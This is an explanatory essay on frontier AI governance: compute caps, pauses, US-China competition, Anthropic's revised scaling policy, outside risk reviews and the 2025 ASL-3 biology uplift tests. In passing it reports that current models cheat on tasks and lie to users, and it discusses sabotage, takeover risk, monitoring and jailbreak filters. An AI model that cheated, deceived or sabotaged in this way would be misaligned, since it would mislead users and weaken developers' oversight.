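The AI Futures Project would start by limiting the inputs to AI research. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) sets out four options. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which a government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run existing ones. Another would reserve, for example, 70 percent of a company's compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research done in the open, leaving 5 percent for everything else. A third would stop companies from using their newest models to automate AI research, perhaps until nine months after training.

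The last option is a limit on risk that outside assessors would enforce. Lifland and colleagues think this would be the best system if governments could run it well, but they consider the science of risk assessment immature and want to slow down while researchers develop it. As an example of a limit, they suggest keeping existential risk below 1 percent a month. A company just under that limit would run a risk of about 11 percent over a year, more than 5,000 times the annual limit that Otto proposed for the Conditional AI Safety Treaty.

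By November, the group had a more detailed plan for an AI R&D compute cap, which would limit the computing power used for AI research and development regardless of a model's test scores. In Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), an example company starts with about 66 percent of its compute going to work that could improve its models, including serving customers whose conversations it later uses for training. Under the cap, this share falls to 20 percent, while the share for serving customers rises to about half.

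To enforce the cap, the company would log each job on its chips, including the hours it took and details that show its purpose, and convert hours on different kinds of chip into a common unit. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs by whether they could improve capabilities. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In the website version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) also want each report to describe around 30 randomly sampled projects that the company has classed as unrelated to capabilities.

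An auditor can use records to determine much of how a company used its chip-hours. It is far harder to determine whether a new system would deceive its developers. Wrongly approving a dangerous model could also lead to a catastrophe, whereas putting a project in the wrong category gives the company more research compute than the rule allows.

Sorting safety research from capabilities research still requires contested judgements. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety, and admit that they cannot give a crisp definition. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably helps with safety but also makes a better product. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, though they think further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. The August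 proposal would avoid some of this sorting by making companies publish nearly all the code and results from their safety compute, so that they would gain little by hiding capabilities research there.

Someone also has to choose the size of the cap. Westover mentions zero, or 10 percent of compute spending at the end of 2026, while Larsen and Dean use 15 percent of compute in their main estimate. The right figure depends on how near and how serious the danger is. People disagree about that, and if-then commitments were designed to avoid having to resolve the disagreement.

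Larsen and Dean estimate that capping research at 15 percent of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a rapid feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI, by roughly a year. They think this delay is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and would use the year to set up a more durable system. A percentage cap also allows more research compute as a company's total compute grows. Cutting the share from 66 to 15 percent reduces research compute by a factor of 4.4, but if total compute tripled every year, research compute would return to its original level in about 16 months. A fixed cap such as Westover's would not rise with total compute.

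The group is less sure that a cap is better than a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to build its successors. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate caps as "similarly good or slightly better" and would combine the two if politics allowed. Under either rule, a government would need a way to audit compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could evade almost any restriction, including a conditional one, by doing the forbidden work on chips that auditors cannot see. He also wants restrictions to slow research on algorithms, not just large training runs, to avoid a sudden jump when training resumes.

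A cap may not be the only way to get more compute for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare taking that compute from capabilities research with taking it from customers. When the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, moving compute from customers to safety early on reduces it to 51 percent. The best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers it by less than one additional percentage point. But the regulator in the model also has to meet a deadline for every capability milestone, so the result is little evidence about the effects of a long delay. The percentages also depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody has measured.

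The closest alternative to the cap would shift resources in the same way, but only after a trigger is met. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wants policymakers to specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company passed a threshold, IFP proposes using incentives to move the company's resources towards serving customers, building applications or making further automation safer. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan argue that the United States should prepare now because these risks may become serious, but that slowing AI could delay new cures and cheap robotic labour. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they are not certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks. They therefore favour measures that would do little harm if the danger never appeared,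 such as better government monitoring and research into verification.

Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, has a similar concern about preparation but thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to brake when it matters most. In his view, an early restriction could give them time to make a later if-then rule work. Fist and Khan would try to do the same preparation without slowing development, which saves money if the danger is distant but leaves the work unfinished if it is close.

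### Halting first and negotiating afterwards

Some advocates think even a slower race is too dangerous. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants the United States to pause AI R&D as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious about an agreement. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, and they would then go as slowly as they could without losing.

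The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, has drafted terms for a much longer halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and would approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would check how owners used the chips, and governments could respond to violations by imposing sanctions or, eventually, disrupting the offending project.

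Scher and colleagues give several reasons for not waiting. Researchers cannot reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments must control its use as well as the training of new ones, which calls for much more intrusive monitoring. Chips also keep spreading, and more states may build secret facilities.

The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would undermine a limit on compute. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. A single breakthrough could shorten that time with little warning.

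This plan would restrict many models that are probably harmless. Its upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, took about four times as much computation as the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues accept that the halt would give up useful capabilities, cost industry money and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, but they consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction worse. People could also keep using existing models, so they would mostly lose the benefits of future ones. Rodriguez argues that today's models could still transform science and medicine, though discoveries that need a stronger model might come decades late.

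*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that nobody knows when extra time will be most valuable, and that pausing too early prevents people from finding out. It favors limits that governments can tighten or loosen, such as a cap that rises over time. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, similarly calls it a blunder to halt and then resume in a worse position, and sees more promise in controlling the speed of AI progress.

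Researchers would still have plenty to study during a halt. Existing models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts, and Scher and colleagues treat the failure to fix these easier problems as evidence that nobody is ready for harder ones. But they expect much harder problems to appear only in more advanced systems, where humanity might not recover from a mistake. Work on today's models may therefore never show that a method is safe for superintelligence, and the draft would keep the halt in place until the field had years of success and broad agreement about its methods.

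A lasting halt would need strong enforcement. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a proposal by more than two dozen researchers to enforce a pause of perhaps ten years through hardware. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Customers would keep their access to AI, but the change would not by itself affect the training chips already in data centres.

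Starting a halt is harder than designing one. Lifland and colleagues believe the US government could already require companies to slow down with little setup time. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog disagrees, saying that no one has used the existing laws this way and that a new rule usually takes 12 to 24 months, after which companies could sue. New legislation would probably need 60 votes in the Senate. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that this is possible after the 2026 elections, but that overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. With these obstacles, a restriction that advocates want today could easily take effect after AI systems have already met the trigger it was meant to replace.

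Supporters of a global pause disagree about whether to ask companies to stop before a law requires it. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* reports that Alexander, a blogger, supports a global pause but objects to urging the most safety-minded companies and countries to stop regardless of what others do. He worries that if the global pause never came, less careful developers would be left in charge. The article replies that people building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to continue.

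### Would China take the lead?

The usual objection to slowing down is that a restriction would hand the lead to an authoritarian government without making the technology any safer. Rodriguez, in *China's AI runs on American chips*, quotes David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts".

The objection assumes that Chinese developers would keep their speed if American ones slowed down. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, gives reasons to doubt this. It puts Chinese models about six or seven months behind American ones, but estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if their developers could not follow American work. Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American models, which is called distillation, and save money by copying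 methods that others have already tested. Part of the estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, which calculated that the leading American companies' roughly sixteenfold advantage in compute should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation closes half of that gap.

If American progress slowed, Chinese developers would have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting compute or automated research would cause the United States to lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it. Withholding finished models from release might preserve the lead or even widen it. These estimates rest on limited data, and the analysis covers moderate restrictions, so it does not show that the United States could safely stop alone. If China were seven months behind and kept its present speed, it would close the gap in 14 months with American developers working at half speed, and in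 seven if they stopped. Chinese developers would probably slow down as they ran out of American work to follow, but a country that halted alone would still eventually lose its lead. Scher and colleagues accept this. They estimate that a purely American pause would gain around six months, and so they insist on a global agreement.

The size of the lead may also change. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late 2026 that tighter rules on renting chips and stronger defences against distillation could put Chinese models up to nine months behind. But a larger lead may not make restriction more acceptable. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes people in Washington who wanted the United States to get further ahead before it slowed down, but could not say how far would be enough. A policy of restricting AI once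 the lead is large enough is itself an if-then rule, and unless it gives a number for the lead, nobody can show that its condition has been met.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants developers to slow down while keeping the democracies' lead as large as possible. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that careful developers can build it safely. Amodei heads Anthropic, so he has a large stake in being allowed to continue.

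An enforceable agreement that included China would address much of Amodei's concern about authoritarian states, though he may doubt that anyone could negotiate or verify one. That leaves his belief that the right choices can make the risks very small. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that he asserts this without really arguing for it. Lifland thinks reducing the risks that far would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China could provide. If Amodei is right that it can be done sooner, a domestic slowdown might be enough.

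Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That is also an if-then commitment, but its trigger is a change in the company's own judgment.

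## The case for flexible goals over fixed triggers

Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously would rather rely on judgement at the time than on a rule written years earlier. Karnofsky makes the fullest argument for this. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, began pushing for a different kind of policy the next month, and led the work on version 3. When the company released it in February 2026, he published a long defence of the change in a personal capacity. He has an obvious interest in the conclusion, since he works for the company whose obligations he was loosening, but he was also criticising a design he had promoted.

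### What the policies were supposed to do

Karnofsky says he had three goals in 2023. The first was to make developers work urgently on safeguards. If a company has said publicly that training a more capable model is unsafe without certain protections, it will try hard to have them ready, because falling short would be embarrassing. The second was to try out practices that regulators could later require. The third was to build agreement about which dangers matter and what might reduce them, partly by getting developers to connect their tests to specific routes to harm.

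None of this requires an unbreakable promise. A company can be embarrassed about missing a target even if it was free to change it, and regulators can copy practices that companies adopted voluntarily. Karnofsky says a large voluntary pause was never one of his core goals, though he acknowledges that Anthropic let people think its policy was more binding than it was.

Karnofsky's best evidence for the first goal concerns jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give answers it should refuse. The ASL-3 standard called for strong protection against them, which is largely why Anthropic's researchers prioritized building filters called Constitutional Classifiers. Engineers also had to fit the filters into the company's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, decided who should be exempt, and checked that partner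 companies offering the models ran the same filters. These people had different managers and priorities, and Karnofsky thinks the work would have failed without a public goal that everyone knew the leadership supported. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

The effect on security was mixed. Some staff believed ASL-3 meant that even a skilled employee with authorised access could not steal the weights, while others thought it did not cover such employees. The company worked hard to limit how fast data could leave its systems. Karnofsky considers that a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks.

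Karnofsky thinks the policy did harm at the level above ASL-3. It implied that Anthropic would have to protect its weights from state hackers once its models reached higher thresholds, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that the models would do so within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such security in time without holding back AI development, perhaps for years. The staff could gamble on ambitious projects that would probably fail, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement did not apply soon. They no longer had the urgency that ASL-3 had produced. He concluded that a goal motivates people best when it is ambitious but achievable. As a comparison, he says he would run five kilometres faster if he were chasing his personal record than if he were chasing the world record.

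The jailbreak filters do not clearly support Karnofsky's case, however, because Anthropic built them under the old policy, when missing the target was supposed to mean a delay. He believes that most of the pressure came from a public goal that leadership supported, and less from the threat of stopping. Both were present, so one company's experience cannot show which mattered more.

### When a rule gets the future wrong

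Karnofsky's central argument is that a rigid commitment helps prevent the wrong decision if its writers foresaw the situation correctly, but makes the right one harder if they did not. That is a risk in AI because the situation changes quickly.

Anthropic's first policy provides some small examples. It required a round of testing every three months, and in 2024 Anthropic reported that one round had finished three days late because the teams were improving their elicitation. The company then extended the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one had pushed teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. The first policy also treated an early ability to replicate and survive without human help as a trigger for the stronger ASL-3 safeguards. A year later, the company decided that this ability, at the level it had specified, did not call for those safeguards, and turned the trigger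 into a checkpoint for further testing. Both explanations are plausible, but the changes also made the policy easier for Anthropic to follow, and Anthropic itself judged whether they were justified.

The earlier cost model assumed that a rule always names the right safeguards. Suppose instead that it sometimes names the wrong ones, which cost as much as the right ones but prevent nothing. One developer always obeys the rule. A more flexible developer picks the right safeguards at the time and ignores every false alarm, but explains away some real warnings. When the rule is certain to name the right safeguards, obeying it works better if the flexible developer would dismiss more than about 6 percent of real warnings. That limit rises to about 28 percent if the rule has an 80 percent chance of being right.

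The choice therefore depends on how well people can predict the safeguards they will need, and on how often a developer under commercial pressure would dismiss a real warning. Karnofsky's experience is good evidence that prediction is hard, but it gives outsiders much less evidence about how often developers would dismiss real warnings.

### Counting the cost to the business

Karnofsky, who says he does not value the company's profits for their own sake, wants as much risk reduction as possible "per unit of business pain". He worries that burdensome measures with small benefits use up the time of the people who care most about safety, since they usually end up doing the work. Staff who think a requirement is unreasonable will satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. Enough requirements like that could turn people against safety work in general.

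This approach makes sense if each improvement lowers the risk a little, and Karnofsky roughly holds that view. He rejects the view that disaster is almost certain unless developers adopt far better precautions than anyone is on track to adopt. Somebody who accepts that second view has little use for his measure, because it would favour a long list of easy improvements that together fall short of what is needed. The measure is also hard to apply fairly, because the company that bears the burden of a safeguard also estimates its benefit. The company can count the engineers and customers it loses to the safeguard, but it has to guess how much risk the safeguard removes.

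He reasons similarly about regulation. In his experience, policymakers care a great deal about whether a safety practice would slow the industry down, so they find it much easier to require what developers already do. On this view, a company may influence the law more by adopting many easy practices than by endorsing a demanding one that nobody follows.

### What version 3 put in place

Under the old policy, a single list of thresholds and safeguards had to serve as advice to the whole industry, a basis for assessing risk in public, and Anthropic's own work plan. Version 3 turned the advice into a set of recommendations, moved the assessments to regular Risk Reports, and replaced the work plan with the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

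Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds. For each one, it lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should do.

| A model can... | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
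| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, probably with much stronger security |
| Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Report on the model's abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Make a strong argument that it will not do so |
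| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Complete listed projects on security, monitoring, alignment and red-teaming, and publish the findings with outside review | Make a strong argument that users, thieves, insiders and the models themselves will not cause a catastrophe |

The recommendations call for arguments because Anthropic now thinks fixed lists of safeguards are too rigid for capabilities that do not exist yet. The company's own plans are more modest than its recommendations. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards, which it could relax if competitors did not match them. It now begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. For example, security against state hackers used to be a commitment and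 is now a recommendation.

A few if-then commitments remain. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model above the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. This commitment lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay as needed to match their precautions. Both conditions depend on other companies, and Anthropic says it will often lack the information to tell whether they are met.

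The Roadmap is a public list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic says the goals are not hard commitments, but it will grade its progress openly and try not to lower a goal simply because it cannot meet it. The Risk Reports, published every three to six months, describe the main dangers, the test results and the safeguards, and explain why the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. They also cover models that only its staff can use, if those add significantly to the risk. If Anthropic concludes that the industry's overall risk is high but carries on largely because its own models add little to it, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, must both approve the report.

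Anthropic revised version 3 four times between April and July 2026, and two of the revisions changed the research threshold. In the first, it clarified that "doubling the rate of progress" refers to AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In the second, it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, so that overall progress did not accelerate. Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", which supports Karnofsky's view that good triggers are hard to write. The revisions also mean that the company was still adjusting the definition as its models approached the threshold.

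### Mapping evidence and preparing early

A different way to keep options open is to ask for more evidence before regulating. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reports that calls for "evidence-based policy" spread during the debate over SB 1047, a California bill that would have forced companies to write safety plans and follow them. Many who used the phrase opposed the bill and doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe. But one group of academics made the idea more concrete by proposing a blueprint that would match conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, with candidate policy responses.

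Transformer points out that this is close to an if-then commitment. The main difference is that the responses are only candidates, so policymakers would still have to choose one when the evidence arrived. They could use everything they had learned by then, but they would have to settle the hardest disagreement at the worst time. Demonstrated harm is also a poor condition for acting on the largest dangers, because the first demonstration might be the catastrophe itself.

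Transformer prefers that governments require companies to write if-then commitments and keep them, without dictating the content. It warns that a legislature that waits for a tripwire to be crossed could then need another 24 months to pass a law. Anyone who asks for evidence should also be willing to name the evidence that would justify action, because refusing makes their position hard to distinguish from opposition to any regulation.

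In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress examined their reasoning in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). It found empirical support for rapid progress towards automation, but a much weaker understanding of how far automation would speed up AI and what risks it would bring. The paper therefore keeps to "low-regret" recommendations, which would be useful under many forecasts. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, says that these would give governments more options.

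Some of the recommendations, which oliviahelens, who works on biosecurity at the institute, helped to write, are about withstanding biological threats. Better defences would also be useful in a natural pandemic, so the case for them doesn't depend on a forecast about AI. Other preparations help only if somebody uses them. Research on verification might let the United States check whether another country had slowed down, but someone would still have to decide when to ask for a slowdown, using either judgement at the time or a threshold. The institute proposes setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of research automation, which is partly a return to an if-then rule.

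### Who decides whether an argument is good enough?

A developer with flexible goals can talk itself into doing what it already wanted to do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for going ahead but decides for itself what counts as one. He accepts that nobody can list every red line in advance, but considers it a bad sign if a company cannot name any.

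Karnofsky thinks the worry about motivated reasoning is fair, and concedes that under version 3 "with flexibility to do the right thing comes flexibility to do nothing". A company could adopt the same policy and publish empty reports. He expects outsiders to compare what companies publish, so that a good report from one puts pressure on the others. He never thought a policy could improve a company in which nobody valued safety, because such a policy would need detailed rules, and people don't understand the risks well enough to write them. He answers the complaint that Anthropic can rewrite its promises whenever it likes by saying that this revision took a year of hard work. If Anthropic misses a Roadmap goal, he expects public embarrassment, annoyed leaders and worse performance reviews.

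Some critics asked why Anthropic could not add the reports and the Roadmap while keeping the old commitments. Karnofsky answers that staff would then have had two conflicting plans, one based on what they could achieve and the other on what would make the risk very low. He also thinks it is easier to write an honest report when an unwelcome finding does not bring severe consequences for the company. That may be true, but without those consequences the policy depends heavily on readers who can spot a weak report and care enough to object.

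Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It relied partly on a survey about how people used Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed this part of the report with access to some unpublished material and concluded that the evidence was inadequate. The sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it.

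METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, an updated version that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, still found the case inadequate.

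METR's review was as candid as the old policy's critics could have wanted, and METR could write it only because Anthropic had explained its reasoning and shared private material. But METR published the review in May, and customers had been using Opus 4.6 since February. The review was reassuring partly because nothing had gone wrong in those months, and a safety policy is supposed to make that kind of evidence unnecessary.

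Anthropic also sought this review by choice. Its policy requires a review only if a report covers a model above the research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that readers cannot judge the conclusion. Karnofsky says suitable reviewers are hard to find, partly because many Anthropic employees belong to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the work. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review at any time. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not done so for the August report.

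Other outside assessments have been more encouraging. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence in a separate report generally clear, though more analysis would help in some places. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR went beyond checking a company's own account. It ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which it assessed the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. METR also stated whether anything it had to leave out was important to its conclusions. This weakens the objection that developers assess themselves, as long as they keep agreeing to take part.

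Anthropic's *Previous goals* lists five goals that had left the Roadmap by October 2026, four completed and one retired. The clearest success was an automated system for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic met this goal almost three months early. It compared the system with the people who had tried to break its biological weapons filters for rewards. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the system beat the best human attempt in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests had taken weeks or months. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, but it chose the test in February, before it knew the result.

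One of Anthropic's security projects shows how flexible goals work in practice. The company planned to work out what its research would involve under extreme security, and to finish the first phase by 15 May. Ten days before the deadline, it moved the date to 30 September so that it could concentrate on more ordinary security improvements. It later judged that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal, although it had put little work into the physical security controls in the original plan. Karnofsky wanted companies to be free to make this sort of change. The reasons Anthropic gave are sensible, though an outsider cannot tell whether they were the only ones.

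The alignment goal raises more doubt. By 1 October, Anthropic was supposed to have a systematic check on whether its training data matched its constitution, which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. It also promised to thoroughly red-team its arguments that the models were safe. On 19 October it retired the goal. It had stopped running the data check routinely because the check found nothing that other reviews had missed, and it had done less red-teaming than it intended. Anthropic still assesses its models' alignment, but it listed no dated alignment goal that month. It also said that month that its systems might be able to automate AI research as soon as early 2027.

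Anthropic reported the shortfall itself, which suggests it was not determined to hide its failures. But the only penalty was any embarrassment that followed, which depends on people reading the safety plan's update log.

Williams and Freund disliked version 3 at first but became more positive as they studied it, partly because no other frontier company explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. They still think Anthropic could have promised more. It could commit to minimum staffing or spending on its Roadmap goals, or require the board's approval before it deploys any model above a certain capability level. Neither promise would require Anthropic to predict years ahead which safeguards will work.

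## Whether capability tests give early warning

Developers need evidence of danger in time to act on it, whether they follow fixed triggers or rely on judgement. In the cost model above, the rule with good parts lost its advantage once the chance of detecting the danger fell below about 71 percent. To detect danger more reliably than that, an indicator has to change before the danger appears, early enough for the developer to get safeguards working. Higher scores also have to correspond closely to more dangerous models, and false alarms should be rare.

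It is hard to design one test that gives both early warning and strong evidence of danger. Cheap question sets can give plenty of warning, but their results are weak evidence that a model is dangerous. Realistic tests provide stronger evidence, but a model that passes one may already be dangerous.

### The ASL-3 decision of May 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections, the first time it had used them. The relevant threshold concerned help for people with basic technical backgrounds, and it then covered radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical and biological ones. Anthropic said at the time that a model needed the stronger protections if it had reached the threshold or if the company had not yet determined that it was "sufficiently far below".

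According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the first hints came from an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was far enough below the threshold but had improved on some tasks that stand in for biological weapons work. Anthropic expected later models to come close to the threshold, and decided to prepare the protections for its next top model even if it had not established that the model needed them.

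Most of the tests on Claude Opus 4 were "rule-out" tests. If a model does badly enough on one of these, the company can conclude that the model lacks the dangerous ability. A "rule-in" test is meant to show that a model has the ability, and is harder to run because it usually needs human participants.

The most direct evidence came from a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to write a plan. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic judged that the risk would stay acceptable if groups with a model scored no more than 2.8 times as high as the control group, and that a score five times as high would mean significant additional risk.

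The control group averaged 25 percent and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 percent, which is a factor of 2.53. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had managed 1.53 in the previous round. Every participant still made at least one critical error. The other tests gave a mixed picture:

| Test | Line that Anthropic set | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the control score, significant risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |
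| First long virology task | Rule out below 0.5, rule in above 0.8 | 0.83 |
| Second long virology task | Same | 0.72 |
| Virology questions with images | Average expert score of 22.1 percent | Above the line, as was Sonnet 3.7 |
| Questions on biological weapons | Match or beat experts on more than 80 percent of 33 questions | 17 of 33 |
| Questions on laboratory research | Human level in all four sets | Human level in three |

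Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also spent three days questioning the model. They thought it substantially increased the risk at certain steps towards a weapon, though it still made errors that would have stopped many would-be attackers. Some outside testers told Anthropic that the model's behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before.

No single result was decisive. The planning result was below the line for acceptable risk, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule the threshold out. One virology score was above the rule-in line, and the other fell in the range where the company's method called for more tests. Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, also scored in that range on both virology tasks (0.55 and about 0.64). Anthropic kept it under the weaker ASL-2 protections, citing its factor of 1.70 in the planning trial and the specialists'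 view that it was clearly less capable. Both decisions look reasonable, but they rested on judgement as well as measurement.

The planning trial was also too small to measure the factor precisely. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 points either way for both averages. If both were off by that much in opposite directions, the true factor could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, a range that includes both lines.

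The control group's score also limited the result. That group averaged 25 percent, so even perfect plans would have scored only four times as much, and no model could have reached the factor of 5. Anthropic's alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if it meant the gap between the two averages, which could be at most 0.75. The trial could help to show that a weak model was below the threshold, but it could hardly have shown that a strong model was above it.

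### The grey zone

Anthropic said it activated the protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution while it was still investigating whether the model needed them, and that it might remove them if the model did not. It also warned that determining whether a model has crossed a threshold takes longer as the model gets closer to it.

In his defence of the new policy, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic had activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a lot of work that included a well-funded randomised trial, it had found no compelling evidence that the risk was high either. He concluded that it had been a mistake to imagine a single line that a model would visibly cross.

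The grey zone lies between the point where a developer can no longer show that the risk is low and the point where anyone can show that it is high. Karnofsky thinks it may be vast and expects developers to spend a long time in it.

When tests can't show whether the risk is high or low, the response depends on the rule's wording. Some rules require safeguards unless the developer can show that the risk is low, while others require them only once somebody has shown that it is high. Anthropic's old policy was of the first kind, so the company added safeguards in May 2025 without proof that they were needed. That was tolerable for a few filters and security measures. If the policy had required Anthropic to stop development, the company would have had to stop for nine months or more on evidence that could not persuade a sceptic. Karnofsky fears that a company that paused alone in those conditions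 would appear to be raising a false alarm.

Anthropic ran many of the tests that failed to settle the question, and much of the difficulty comes from the tests themselves. Good written answers may be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory, and Anthropic acknowledges in its card that it does not know how much hands-on skill matters compared with knowledge.

### Novices in a laboratory

A large trial has since measured some of that gap. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked for eight weeks on tasks that together imitate making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned each participant to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants could use AI. Participants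 got a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions for the experiments.

The trial tested leading models from Google and OpenAI as well as the Claude Opus 4 series, which makes it directly relevant to the ASL-3 decision. None of the models had safety filters switched on. It is unclear whether this is the trial Karnofsky mentioned. He did not name it, and he described its results as still to come in the month this paper appeared.

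Only four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2 percent) finished the three core tasks, against five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). This doesn't show that the models helped, but it doesn't rule out a substantial benefit either. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from models cutting the success rate by three quarters to models multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. At the rates they saw, they estimate that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

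People with AI models did better on four of the five separate tasks, most clearly at keeping human cells alive, where 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without models. They reached that goal about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. But people with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, which fits a modest benefit better than none.

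Claude Opus 4 and its contemporaries probably helped beginners a little, but probably did not turn them into competent virologists within eight weeks. The ASL-3 activation therefore looks like either an early alarm or a false one, and which one depends on what later models can do.

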